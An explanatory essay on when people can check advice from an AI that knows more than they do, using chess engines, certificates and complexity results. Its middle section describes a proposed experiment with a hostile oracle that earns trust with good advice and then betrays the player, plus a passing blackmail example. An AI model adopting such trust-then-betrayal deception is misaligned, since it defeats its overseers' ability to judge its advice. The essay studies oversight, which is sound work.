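# Checking advice from an AI that knows more than you: when it works and when it fails

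## What checking advice means, and why chess is the test case

Checking advice means testing a recommendation before acting on it. This becomes difficult when the adviser knows far more than the person asking, because that person would need the same knowledge to judge the answer. Patients have this problem with surgeons, and chess players have had it with computers since the late 1990s. AI safety researchers, who work on keeping AI systems from doing harm, study it because people now take advice from AI on many other subjects.

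Suppose a beginner uses a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human. In one game the engine recommends a move and labels it "mate in two", which means the beginner will win on the second move whatever the opponent does. In another game it recommends a quiet move, one that captures nothing and makes no immediate threat, and scores it slightly above the alternatives.

The beginner can confirm the first recommendation. Chess players name the columns of the board a to h and the rows 1 to 8. Suppose White, the beginner, has rooks on a6 and b5 and a king on g1, while Black has only a king, on e7. A rook attacks along its row and its column. The engine recommends moving the rook from b5 to b7, which attacks the Black king. The other rook guards row 6, so the king must retreat to d8, e8 or f8. In all three cases the rook on a6 then moves to a8, attacking the king and leaving it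 no safe square, which is checkmate and wins the game. Anyone who knows how rooks move can check the three replies in a minute.

A beginner cannot check the quiet move in a similar way. A typical middlegame position allows about thirty legal moves, so three moves by each player make some 730 million possible sequences, and hardly any of them finish the game. The engine can display its predicted sequence, but that sequence ends in another position the beginner cannot judge.

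An *adviser* is a system or person that recommends an action and knows more about the task than the person asking. A *check* is a procedure the person asking carries out that tends to give a different result when the advice is wrong than when it is right. Working through the three king moves is a check. Asking the engine to show its recommendation again is not, since a faulty engine would show the same bad move. *Trust* is acting on advice because of what one believes about the adviser. Trust can be reasonable, because a beginner who plays every quiet move the engine recommends will do much better than one who doesn't. But the engine's record is evidence about the engine, and the beginner can't use it to tell when a particular recommendation is bad.

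A person may also be able to check a recommendation they could not have produced. White has 33 legal moves in the rook position, and a player with advice has to examine only one of them instead of finding the right one unaided. Producing an answer can be much harder than this. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) gives the example of Rubik's cube. Anyone can turn the faces as instructed and see whether the colours line up, but mathematicians needed 15 years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in at most 20. Turning the faces confirms that a solution works, but not that it is the shortest. Likewise, the engine's "this mates" is a claim about one move, while "this is slightly better" compares a move with all the others.

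People disagree about how much the ability to recognise good answers helps in finding them. In the comments on Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that a reliable judge of plans is most of what one needs, because one can train a neural network to imitate the judge and then train a second system to produce plans the network approves. Another replied that if one plan in a hundred million is good and each takes ten hours to assess, it would take roughly 100,000 years to find the first good one. The first participant answered that a judge can also rank bad plans against each other, so a learning system can improve step by step, and that such training works this way in practice. Ranking helps where a nearly good answer resembles a good one. It doesn't help with a problem such as reversing a hash function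 (a scrambling procedure that is easy to run forwards), because a near miss there looks no better than a random guess.

### The chess a reader needs

Players measure strength by *rating*, or Elo. The gap between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven, counting draws as half. Magnus Carlsen led the December 2026 world list with 2804 and was the only player above 2800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*. Chess engines are much stronger. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine, describe version 18 as stronger than any human even on old hardware. On the best hardware, it can search more than 500 million positions a second. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more rating points.

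An engine scores positions in *centipawns*, hundredths of the value of a pawn. A score of +30 means that White's position is better by about a third of a pawn, an advantage that a master might notice but a beginner would not. A *line* is a sequence of moves and replies from a given position. A *forced reply* is a move the opponent must make because every alternative is illegal or loses at once. Forced replies make long lines manageable because they leave one or two replies to consider instead of thirty.

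In principle, every chess position has a true value behind its centipawn score. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) defines that value from White's side. A finished game is worth 1 if White won, 0.5 if it was drawn and 0 if Black won. Any other position has the highest value White can reach in one move, or the lowest Black can reach if it is Black's turn. Working backwards from finished games would solve chess, but the game is too large. Programmers have done it for endings with few pieces, and the best-known database covers all endings with at most six pieces.

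The claim "slightly better" is odd because, under perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and two moves that an engine scores at +30 and +10 may both lead to draws. The difference between them is often how easily the opponent will go wrong. Miller and colleagues point out that some drawn positions are so simple that a grandmaster never loses them, while others demand a series of difficult moves, and that this difference lies in human minds rather than in the rules of chess. A beginner who wanted to check the claim about the quiet move would first have to decide whether it means a better result under perfect play or a position where the opponent is more likely to go wrong.

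### The oracle idea and the 2012 exchange

The wider question comes from a proposal to let AI systems much more capable than people do nothing but answer questions. If such a system acted freely on goals that its builders had specified badly, people might be unable to stop it. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "Oracle AI". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and finds considerable difficulties even with that. An oracle affects the world only through what people do with its answers, so its safety depends partly on whether they can tell a good answer from a harmful one.

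In May of the same year, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that this picture made the problem look harder than it was. The Singularity Institute was Yudkowsky's research organisation. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He called such software a *tool*. In his account, a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other options that scored well. An *agent* makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. He counted the chess engine Rybka as a tool.

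Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles. The oracles in the literature had their own goals, and their builders hoped either to confine them or to make them want to be helpful. He thought a tool has no goals. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect it to display the result deceptively.

Yudkowsky's reply concentrated on the second step. Suppose Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, recommends moving a pawn to avoid losing. The reason for the move is a search tree of billions of move sequences, each ending in a position to which the program has assigned a rough score, and the machine contains no shorter explanation. His second example was a DNA sequence that would supposedly produce a protein to cure cancer. People could not verify for themselves even that the protein would fold as predicted. Requiring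 the system to prefer plans that people understand would make it select explanations for their effect on the reader, which Yudkowsky thought opened new ways to go wrong.

In the comments, Karnofsky answered that he couldn't read a dump of Google Maps' calculations either, but the route map was an interface that let him understand its prediction. He said software developers had repeatedly built such interfaces. Yudkowsky responded that Google Maps is very simple compared with the programs at issue. He pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms and provided almost no explanation for any recommendation. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for understanding its recommendations. Neither produced evidence on this point.

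Their two examples support a narrower conclusion than either man drew. A driver can check a map's route without knowing how it was found, by seeing that the streets connect and the distance is plausible, but must take it on trust that the route is the fastest. Deep Blue's pawn move offers nothing similar to check, and the only evidence for it is the search itself. The protein lies in between, because reading the sequence reveals little but a laboratory can make the protein and see how it folds. Whether a person can check advice therefore depends more on what the advice claims than on how clever the adviser is.

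### One oracle of unknown loyalty

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued from examples, while Miller and colleagues proposed an experiment. A player faces an opponent of equal strength and gets advice from a single oracle much stronger than both. The oracle is randomly assigned the goal of making the player win or making the player lose. The player knows the probability of each goal but not which one the oracle has. The oracle is likely enough to want the player to lose that ignoring all its advice would be better than following all of it, so the player can benefit only by following some recommendations and rejecting others.

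They planned to train four AI systems by self-play: the advised player, the two oracles and the opponent. The opponent would train separately so that it never learned to exploit the presence of an oracle. An oracle's message could be one move, several moves, or moves with reasons attached. To measure whether the advice made any difference, the player would choose a move before seeing the recommendation, then either keep that move or switch to a recommended one. They hoped to find how likely an oracle had to be friendly before players did better by considering its advice than by ignoring it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for the oracle approach than one of 20%. Humans could later replace the AI player. The paper is a proposal and reports no games, though people have since played chess with lying advisers.

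Even without games, the set-up implies that a hostile oracle cannot simply recommend bad moves, because a player who sees an obvious blunder stops listening. The oracle has to steer towards positions where a move looks good to a person but fails several moves later, so it must understand human players as well as chess. This is risky. If the opponent misses the refutation, the player may notice it and realise that the oracle is hostile. If the oracle first recommends strong moves to build confidence, the player may reach a position that wins without further help.

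A hostile oracle can send any message that a friendly one can. Assurances and arguments are therefore useless except where the player can test them. This is a problem for the friendly oracle too, because the best move often looks strange to people. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and beat Stockfish in 2017 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, played in a style that struck masters as alien. A friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move because the player will recognise it as sound.

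A hostile oracle cannot always act like a friendly one without defeating its own purpose, as Miller and colleagues show with a game of doors. Behind one door is a great prize, behind another a small prize, and behind the rest nothing. The player opens two doors, one after the other, with a recommendation before each. If a friendly oracle is likely enough, it can prove itself by pointing to the great prize at once. A hostile oracle would never do that, since it could then use the player's trust to deprive them of the small prize at most. This proof fails if there is also a trap that does more harm than the great prize does good, and that works only on the second door the player opens. The hostile oracle would then give away the great prize to earn the trust it needs for the trap. A record of good advice is reassuring only if no later betrayal would be worth more to the adviser than everything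 it has given up so far.

Checking the move itself avoids this difficulty because the player doesn't need to know whether the oracle is loyal. In the rook position, it makes no difference who recommended b7. Miller and colleagues give a general version in which the player picks the input to a mathematical function and receives the output as payoff. If the player can easily compute the output, a hostile oracle can only waste a little of their time. Now suppose the player can only estimate the output, but is usually right. A move that looks decent probably is decent if it came from a random source, but if an oracle recommended it, it is probably much better or much worse than it looks, because the oracle chose it based on things the player can't see.

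### Where chess resembles other advice, and where it does not

Several features make chess convenient for studying this problem. The rules are fixed, the goal is clear, and both players can see the whole position. Superhuman advisers already exist and are free, and researchers can widen or narrow the gap between adviser and player by changing the adviser's computing power. Most importantly, an engine can score every recommendation after the game, so nobody has to argue about whether the advice was good. These scores are exact for endings in the databases. Elsewhere they are estimates, which are far better than anything the players could produce but least informative about small differences, such as the one made by the quiet move.

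Chess also resembles harder problems in that the adviser cannot hand over the whole plan in advance. In the discussion under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares noted that the tree of possible games is too large to write down, so a chess oracle has to see each new position and then recommend one more move that is hard to interpret. Others wondered whether a clever book of forcing lines could replace the oracle. One commenter tried a well-known opening and multiplied the frequencies with which Black plays each expected reply. After six moves, the chance of still being in the book was 20%, and a typical game needs about thirty moves. Long projects in research or business are presumably even harder to plan out in advance, so a person taking advice on them will have to judge each step without a full plan to compare it with.

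Chess differs from real life in ways that mostly make it the easier case. A chess recommendation is a legal move and affects nothing outside the board. Advice on how to beat a grandmaster in the real world has no such limit. Another commenter imagined an oracle that first tells the player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, and the question turns out to be blackmail. In most practical matters, people also cannot state their goal as exactly as "checkmate", and no stronger program exists to check the answers afterwards. A lost game does little harm, and the player can start another.

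Loyalty is also simpler in chess. To keep the design simple, each oracle aims for either a win or a loss. Miller and colleagues suggest variants with stranger aims, such as an oracle whose only aim is to get the opponent's queen captured, which would give excellent advice for most of the game. They also warn that developers who learn to outwit a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they could handle a general one, which could persuade them in ways no chess program can.

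## Which kinds of advice have a short check

Advice usually comes as an instruction, such as "move the rook to b7" or "buy this fridge". An instruction is neither true nor false, so a person has to work out what it claims before checking it. "Buy this fridge" may mean that the fridge fits the gap in the kitchen, which the buyer can check with a tape measure. It may also mean that the fridge keeps food cold however hot the kitchen gets, that no other fridge at the price is as good, or that this one will last ten years. It may even mean that the buyer ought to care more about electricity bills than about looks. Roughly speaking, each of these claims is harder to check than the one before, mostly because of its form rather than its subject.

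### "Here is a thing with this property"

The easiest claims to check are claims that something exists, when the AI also gives an example. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes an AI that looks at a maze and answers whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers yes, the person must search the maze or trust the answer. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Following the line takes longer for longer routes, but searching the maze may mean exploring every dead end. The drawn route is a *certificate*, extra information supplied with an answer that makes the answer quick to confirm.

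Another example is map colouring, which asks whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. A map of 50 regions has about 7 × 10²³ possible colourings, far too many to try one by one. But the map has at most 144 pairs of neighbours, so anyone can check a finished colouring in a few minutes. Computer scientists call a problem *NP* if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

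A certificate can often prove only a "yes" answer. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is none, because another route may work. An AI that answers "there is no way out" has no route to draw, though in a flat maze it could trace an unbroken wall separating the entrance from the exit. For map colouring, complexity theorists don't expect every "no" to have a short proof.

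A certificate also makes an unreliable adviser usable. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), John D. Cook gives the example of differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes. The techniques for solving them can seem to come from nowhere, but students can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. This check works whether the solution came from a theorem, a lucky guess or an AI that is often wrong.

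In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function has a polynomial inverse, so two different inputs can never give the same output. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) gives the counterexample, a function of three variables. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The last of the function's three parts is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. The first input makes every term zero, and the second gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also zero. The other two parts take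 a little longer to check, and the determinant takes tedious but simple calculus.

Finding the function was harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). A typical function of this size has 120 coefficients to adjust in each part, but a constant determinant requires about 1,300 other coefficients to be zero, so a brute-force search looked hopeless. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had a machine-checked version of the counterexample on the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). When Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, Claude answered that nobody had found one. He didn't have to decide which AI answer to believe, because he could check the counterexample by working through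 the fractions.

Checking a counterexample also works in only one direction. Two inputs with the same output are enough to refute the conjecture, but no list of examples that fit it could have proved it. *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, in Smithsonian Magazine, quotes Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University making a related point, that a single counterexample is a much smaller achievement than a proof of the conjecture would have been.

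### "This works whatever the opponent does"

"Mate in two" means that there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move that gives checkmate. *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess* (Fraenkel, 1996) separates games from ordinary existence questions because "there is" and "for every" keep alternating in a game. A single winning line therefore doesn't prove the claim, because the opponent may not follow it.

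Suppose an engine announces mate in *n* and supplies the player's answer to every reply. The opponent replies *n* − 1 times, because the player's last move is checkmate. If the opponent has *r* choices each time, a full check means following *r*ⁿ⁻¹ lines. The rook position from earlier has *r* = 3 and *n* = 2, which makes three lines. With 30 choices each time, a mate in three has 30² = 900 lines and a mate in five has 30⁴ = 810,000. With two choices, the same mates have 4 and 16 lines. At ten seconds a line, 16 lines take less than three minutes, 900 take two and a half hours, and 810,000 take about 94 days of continuous checking.

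The time it takes to check a mate depends more on how many replies the opponent has than on the length of the mate. A beginner can confirm a mate in five with two possible replies to each move much faster than a mate in three with thirty. If every reply is forced, there is only one line to follow, however long it is.

The engine's help still removes a lot of work. If each side has 30 choices per move, a player checking the engine's mate in three has to consider only the opponent's replies, which gives 900 lines. Without the engine, the player would also have to try their own moves, which gives 30⁵ lines, or 24.3 million.

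Advice can still have a short check when the number of possible lines of play is huge. Fraenkel describes a game in which two players take turns subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from a number, and whoever reaches zero wins. Suppose the number starts at 1,000,000, the opponent goes first, and an adviser recommends always answering 1 with 3, 2 with 2 and 3 with 1. The opponent can play against this advice in 3²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways, but the advice can be checked without examining them. Since 1,000,000 is a multiple of 4 and each pair of moves subtracts exactly 4, the opponent always faces a multiple of 4, and the player following the advice reaches zero.

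The rook position has a small pattern of the same kind. After the move to b7, the rooks guard rows 6 and 7, so the king has to go to row 8, where the check from a8 works on any square. A player who notices this has covered all three replies at once. To verify a claim about "whatever the opponent does", a beginner needs either a small number of replies or a reason that covers them all.

### "This is better than the alternatives"

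An explanation that compares the options helps a person check a recommendation against the alternatives. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and an AI that recommends the nearest one. If the AI draws the route to that exit, the person can confirm that the route is open but not that the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld hypothesize that the drawing would help only if it showed the shortest route to each of the three exits. Even then, the person would have to trust that each drawn route is the shortest to its exit.

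The AI could provide a better certificate, one that shows no shorter route exists, by writing a number on every square, starting with 0 at the entrance. If the numbers on connected squares never differ by more than one, no route can reach an exit marked 40 in fewer than 40 steps. Checking the numbers takes longer than tracing the route, but it doesn't require searching for other routes.

Nobody knows how to supply anything like those numbers for an engine's score of +0.3. A person could confirm the engine's search only by repeating it, and would then know what the engine computed but not whether the move is good. To check even a more exact claim, such as "this move draws and all the others lose", the player would need an answer to every reply after the recommended move, right to the end of the game, and a winning plan for the opponent after each of the 29 other moves. With 30 replies at each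 turn and 40 turns still to play, each plan would have about 10⁵⁹ lines.

The main evidence that chess has no shortcut like the multiples of 4 comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An ordinary chessboard has only one size, so Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein considered chess on boards of *n* by *n* squares. In 1981 they proved that deciding who wins is EXPTIME-complete, a result that David Eppstein lists in *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, where the work multiplies again and again as the problem grows. "Complete" means that no problem in the class is harder. So no polynomial-time method can solve every position on every size of board.

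This theorem is about solving positions, not about whether solved positions have short certificates. If every winning position on large boards had a certificate that a computer could check in polynomial time, so would every "yes" answer to every problem in EXPTIME. Complexity theorists think that very unlikely, but Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof doesn't rule it out.

The proof also has no strict implications for the ordinary board. Ordinary chess is finite, as Plus Magazine notes in *practice makes perfect*, so a large enough table could list the best move in every position, and looking one up would be quick. The proof doesn't make any particular position hard, either. For example, mating a lone king with two rooks is easy. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein also left out the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

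The theorem does give a reason to doubt that anyone will find a simple pattern. Fraenkel (2006) points out that the number of possible moves is a bad reason for calling chess hard, since moderately sized games of nim, in which players take objects from heaps, have more moves and a very easy winning strategy. He thinks a similarly easy strategy for chess is "rather unlikely", largely because of the result for large boards. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?* reaches a similar conclusion, expecting rules of thumb to capture a lot of chess but simple analysis to fail on a hard core of tactics. These arguments are persuasive, but they don't prove that the quiet move has no short certificate.

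### "This will happen" and "this is what you should want"

When an adviser predicts that a borrower will repay a loan, the facts that would confirm or refute the prediction don't exist yet. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications. The AI makes the same prediction for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Nobody could have foreseen the difference by studying the applications, so any check made beforehand is limited. It can also take a long time to find out whether advice was right. In a forum discussion about delegating work to AI, one engineer listed zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas whose faults people discovered only after building and selling them.

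People can score a forecast once the outcome is known. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) finds that checkers are both easy to run and dependable only in formal domains such as proofs, running programs and the rules of games. For other claims, it proposes scoring stated probabilities against real outcomes, with a rule that rewards honesty. A common rule of this kind counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the stated probability. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Such a score is useful, but it measures past forecasts, so someone who relies on it for the next forecast is trusting the adviser without checking the advice itself.

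Advice about what to want is even harder to check, because later events may never settle it. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives an example in the comments on his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wants to know which fridge is best according to his long-term values. He can't write a test that only the best fridge would pass, because the values he states and the values his choices reveal both differ slightly from his long-term values. Even a mathematical proof wouldn't help, because it would start from assumptions about his values, and he couldn't tell whether those assumptions were right.

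Another commenter replied that the certificate is missing because nobody has stated the property it should certify, not because of limited computing power. If Wentworth had a formula that gave each fridge a score, he could score them all and buy the one with the highest score. In chess, by contrast, checkmate is clearly defined, and the only difficulty is the number of lines to check.

### Everyday advice

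Most advice contains several claims, so a person can often check part of it quickly and still not know whether to follow it.

| Advice | Main form of the claim | Cheapest check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | Here is a thing with this property | Have a proof checker confirm every step | Whether the formal statement says what the person meant |
| A program | This works whatever the input | Run it on cases with known answers | Other inputs, security holes, and wishes nobody wrote down |
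| A sourced fact | Here is a passage that supports this | Open the source and read the passage | Whether the source is right |
| A diagnosis | This hidden cause explains the symptoms, and this treatment will help | Do a test that would come out differently if the cause were something else | The test's own errors, and how this patient will respond |
| An investment | This will do better than the alternatives | Confirm the fees, the accounts and other present facts | Future prices, and how much risk the person should want |
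| A negotiating strategy | This works whatever the other side does | Have someone play the other side and try to defeat it | Replies that nobody thought of |

The checks in the first three rows are quick enough to become habits. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, gives nearly the same list for language models: running the code, giving the proof to a proof checker, and clicking the link to see whether the page exists. Reading the page is a better check than seeing that it exists. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a reliable biography, that sentence alone is enough to confirm the answer.

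Programs are harder to check than they look. Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, notes that tests confirm only the facts someone chose to state, and doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for one system. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input unlike any that was tested. A stricter alternative is to state exactly what the code should do, so that a computer can prove the code does it, but Wentworth finds that writing this statement takes at least as much work as writing the code.

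The negotiating strategy, like a mate in *n*, has to work whatever the other side does. A chess player can check the mate because the rules limit the possible replies, but a negotiator can't list everything the other side might do. They may walk out, bring in a lawyer or offer something nobody had mentioned. Rehearsing with a friend can show that a strategy is bad, but not that it works against everyone.

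### Is checking easier than finding?

Many people who work on AI believe that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) makes the case with everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Engineers may need years to build a site like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Answering some questions requires browsing hundreds of web pages, but confirming a proposed answer takes only a few searches.

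Wei also describes tasks where checking an answer takes as long as producing it, or longer. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Confirming every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Recommending a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a mathematics competition, and with a good set of tests, a programmer doesn't have to read every line of code.

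Wei derives from this what he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked. If he is right, AI advisers will improve fastest on the questions where people could most easily catch their mistakes. An adviser's skill at sudoku or programming would then be weak evidence that its diet advice is good.

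Wentworth believes that if he picked a random object in his house, such as a keyboard or a chair, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. For example, his neck gets sore at a badly arranged desk, but he adjusts to the awkward angle without thinking, and the pain comes hours later. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't look for. He wrote this to explain why he doubts that people can safely delegate AI safety research to AI, but the argument applies to any buyer who knows less than the seller.

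Several commenters objected that Wentworth had refuted a claim nobody was making, because "checking is easier than finding" doesn't mean that checking is easy. A buyer who misses a fault in a chair is still much better at judging chairs than at building them, and can confirm a chair's main property by sitting on it. Wentworth answered that the properties people can easily check usually leave out some that matter to them.

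Both sides are right, but about different kinds of claim. In most of Wei's best examples, the person gets an object and a fixed list of conditions to check. Wentworth's examples are claims that nothing important is wrong, or that something is the best choice for a particular person, and no one has a complete list of what to check. Wei's website example involves both kinds of claim. A visitor can see that the photographs load, but not whether a stranger could steal the passwords. In chess, a beginner can check a forced mate if the opponent has few replies, but not a quiet move, because the refutation could be anywhere in the next twenty moves and the beginner doesn't know where to look.

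One commenter thought the danger was limited because a reviewer can send back anything too hard to follow, and expected that a good reviewer would rarely feel sure about work they had misjudged. An experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar suggests that such mistakes become more common when someone chooses advice for how good it looks. They hid short programs made of four arithmetic steps and generated candidate programs to match them. One judge ran each candidate on eight inputs and counted the correct outputs. The other, a simple statistical model, scored candidates using only their length and which steps appeared, singly and in neighbouring pairs. A random candidate got 8% of the outputs right. When each judge selected from 2,048 candidates, the programs chosen by running them got 83% right. Those chosen by the superficial judge got 10% right, which was worse than when it had fewer candidates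 to choose from. In a larger version of the experiment, the superficial judge's choices stopped improving but did not collapse. No candidate was written to deceive, but searching for high scores from the superficial judge was enough to find incorrect programs that looked right.

A second adviser can make such flaws easier to catch. Proving that a program has no security hole means ruling out every possible attack, but an adviser who says there is a hole can prove it by breaking in. In chess, an adviser who says your quiet move loses can show you the winning reply, and if the rest is forced, a beginner can follow it to the end. As with the maze, this works in only one direction, because a failed attack rules out only that attack.

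## Telling a simple case from a complicated one

A beginner can follow a line that wins a pawn after four moves by each player if every reply is forced, but probably not if both players have two or three reasonable moves at every step. A grandmaster might follow either line in seconds. How hard advice is to check therefore depends on both the case and the person checking it, and researchers have tried to measure both in chess.

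### Counting close choices

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, starts from the gap between the engine's scores for the best and second-best moves. He assumes that a player can tell the two moves apart if the gap is large and is close to guessing if it is small, relative to *d*, which is roughly the smallest difference the player can see. He sets *d* at 100 centipawns for a beginner, 50 for an intermediate player and 10 for an expert. The player then picks the better move with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/*d*)), which is 73% when the gap equals *d* and approaches 50% as the gap approaches zero.

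To find a whole line, the player has to pick the best move at every half-move, for both sides. The chance of doing so is the product of the separate probabilities. Barthelemy converts it into an *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in which one bit corresponds to one fifty-fifty choice:

*S* = the sum, over all half-moves, of log₂(1 + e^(−gap/*d*))

A half-move adds almost nothing to *S* when one choice is obvious, and one bit when two choices are equal. A line of eight half-moves therefore has an entropy between 0 and 8 bits.

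Suppose the gap is 300 centipawns at each of the eight half-moves. For a beginner, *d* is 100, so gap/*d* is 3 and e⁻³ is about 0.05. Each half-move then adds 0.07 bits, for a total of about 0.6 bits. If every gap is 30, each half-move adds 0.8 bits and the total is 6.4. For an expert, *d* is 10, so the same gaps of 30 total only 0.6 bits. The percentages in the table are the chances of finding the whole line.

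| Player | *d* | Every gap is 300 | Every gap is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100 | 0.6 bits (68%) | 6.4 bits (1%) |
| Intermediate | 50 | 0.03 bits (98%) | 5.0 bits (3%) |
| Expert | 10 | 0 bits (100%) | 0.6 bits (68%) |

Barthelemy treats 4 bits as roughly the most that people can manage, which corresponds to 16 equally likely outcomes, or to eight half-moves of which four are forced and four are open. This threshold is a judgment rather than a measured limit, and he cites older psychological research in which people were most comfortable with 2 to 3 bits. If all the gaps in a line are equal, a beginner stays under 4 bits only when each gap exceeds 88 centipawns, compared with 9 for an expert.

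He applied the formula to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, which contained about 9,500 positions. Stockfish scored 64% of them within one pawn of equal. With the beginner's value of *d*, the average entropy was between 6 and 7 bits at every stage of the game. With the expert's value, it started at about 4 bits and soon fell. Lines that were difficult for experts occurred mostly in nearly equal positions, but lines that were difficult for beginners were common even when one side was ahead by four pawns. A beginner therefore can't assume the winning line is easy to follow just because the screen shows a large advantage.

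No beginners took part in this study. The "beginner" is a rough value of *d* that Barthelemy estimated from other research and applied to games between some of the world's best players. His formula also models finding a line, so it is only a proxy for checking one. A person who already has the engine's line doesn't need to find their own four moves, which reduces the 6.4 bits to 3.2. But they also have to follow another line for every plausible reply that the engine's line leaves out, and the formula doesn't include that work.

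Large gaps aren't always easy to see, either. *Estimating the Difficulty of Chess Puzzles* (Björkqvist, 2025) shows a position in which White's bishop stands between the two queens and nothing defends Black's queen. White gives up the bishop with a check, Black has to respond to the check, and White takes the queen. The right move in such a puzzle is far better than the others, so by Barthelemy's formula almost everyone should find it. But puzzles on the website that supplied the paper's data have ratings from roughly 500 to 3000, which depend on how often people solve them. A beginner may never think of giving up the bishop, yet could confirm the idea within seconds of seeing it.

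### When the best move changes with depth

In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, Guid and Bratko (2006) compared world champions from different eras. Champions who preferred calm positions had fewer chances to go wrong, so the comparison needed a measure of complexity. Guid and Bratko had the engine Crafty search each position at every depth from two to twelve half-moves. Whenever the best move changed from one depth to the next, they added the difference in rating between the new best move and the second-best to the position's complexity score. Suppose Crafty chooses a knight move up to depth 5, switches at depth 6 to a rook move rated 0.4 pawns above the second-best, and switches again at depth 9 to a pawn move rated 0.3 pawns above the second-best. The complexity is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Across more than 37,000 positions, the champions' average error grew with complexity.

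Under Barthelemy's formula, a choice between two equal moves is the hardest there is, whereas under Guid and Bratko's, switching between equal moves adds no difficulty because a player can't go wrong with either. Both views make sense for someone checking advice, but they apply to different claims. When two moves are almost equal, it is very hard to confirm that one is the best, though it may be easy to confirm that it is good enough.

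*Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge* (Biswas and Regan, 2015) studied chess moves whose scores change as an engine searches deeper. Some moves are traps that score well in a shallow search and badly in a deep one. Others look poor until the engine searches far ahead, and players found the best move much harder to spot when it was of this second kind. Players rated around 2200 chose the best move 62% of the time when its score changed little with depth, but only 21% of the time when its score rose the most. For players rated around 2700, the figures were 72% and 29%. Players rated 500 points higher therefore chose the best move about ten percentage points more often, whereas a late-appearing advantage lowered both groups' rates by about forty.

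Measures that rely on depth can also miss what people find difficult. Stoiljkovikj (2015), in *Computer-based estimation of the difficulty of chess tactical problems*, reports that Guid and Bratko's method works badly on puzzles. An engine solves most puzzles in a very shallow search, so its best move never changes and the method rates a puzzle as simple even when many people fail to solve it. Stoiljkovikj got better results by having an engine build a small tree of only the moves a person would plausibly consider. Björkqvist combined engine scores with a program that predicts human moves, and won a competition with 31 teams. His estimates were still typically off by about 230 rating points, even though his program had the solutions. By the rating formula, that is the difference between a puzzle someone solves half the time and one they solve nearly 80% of the time.

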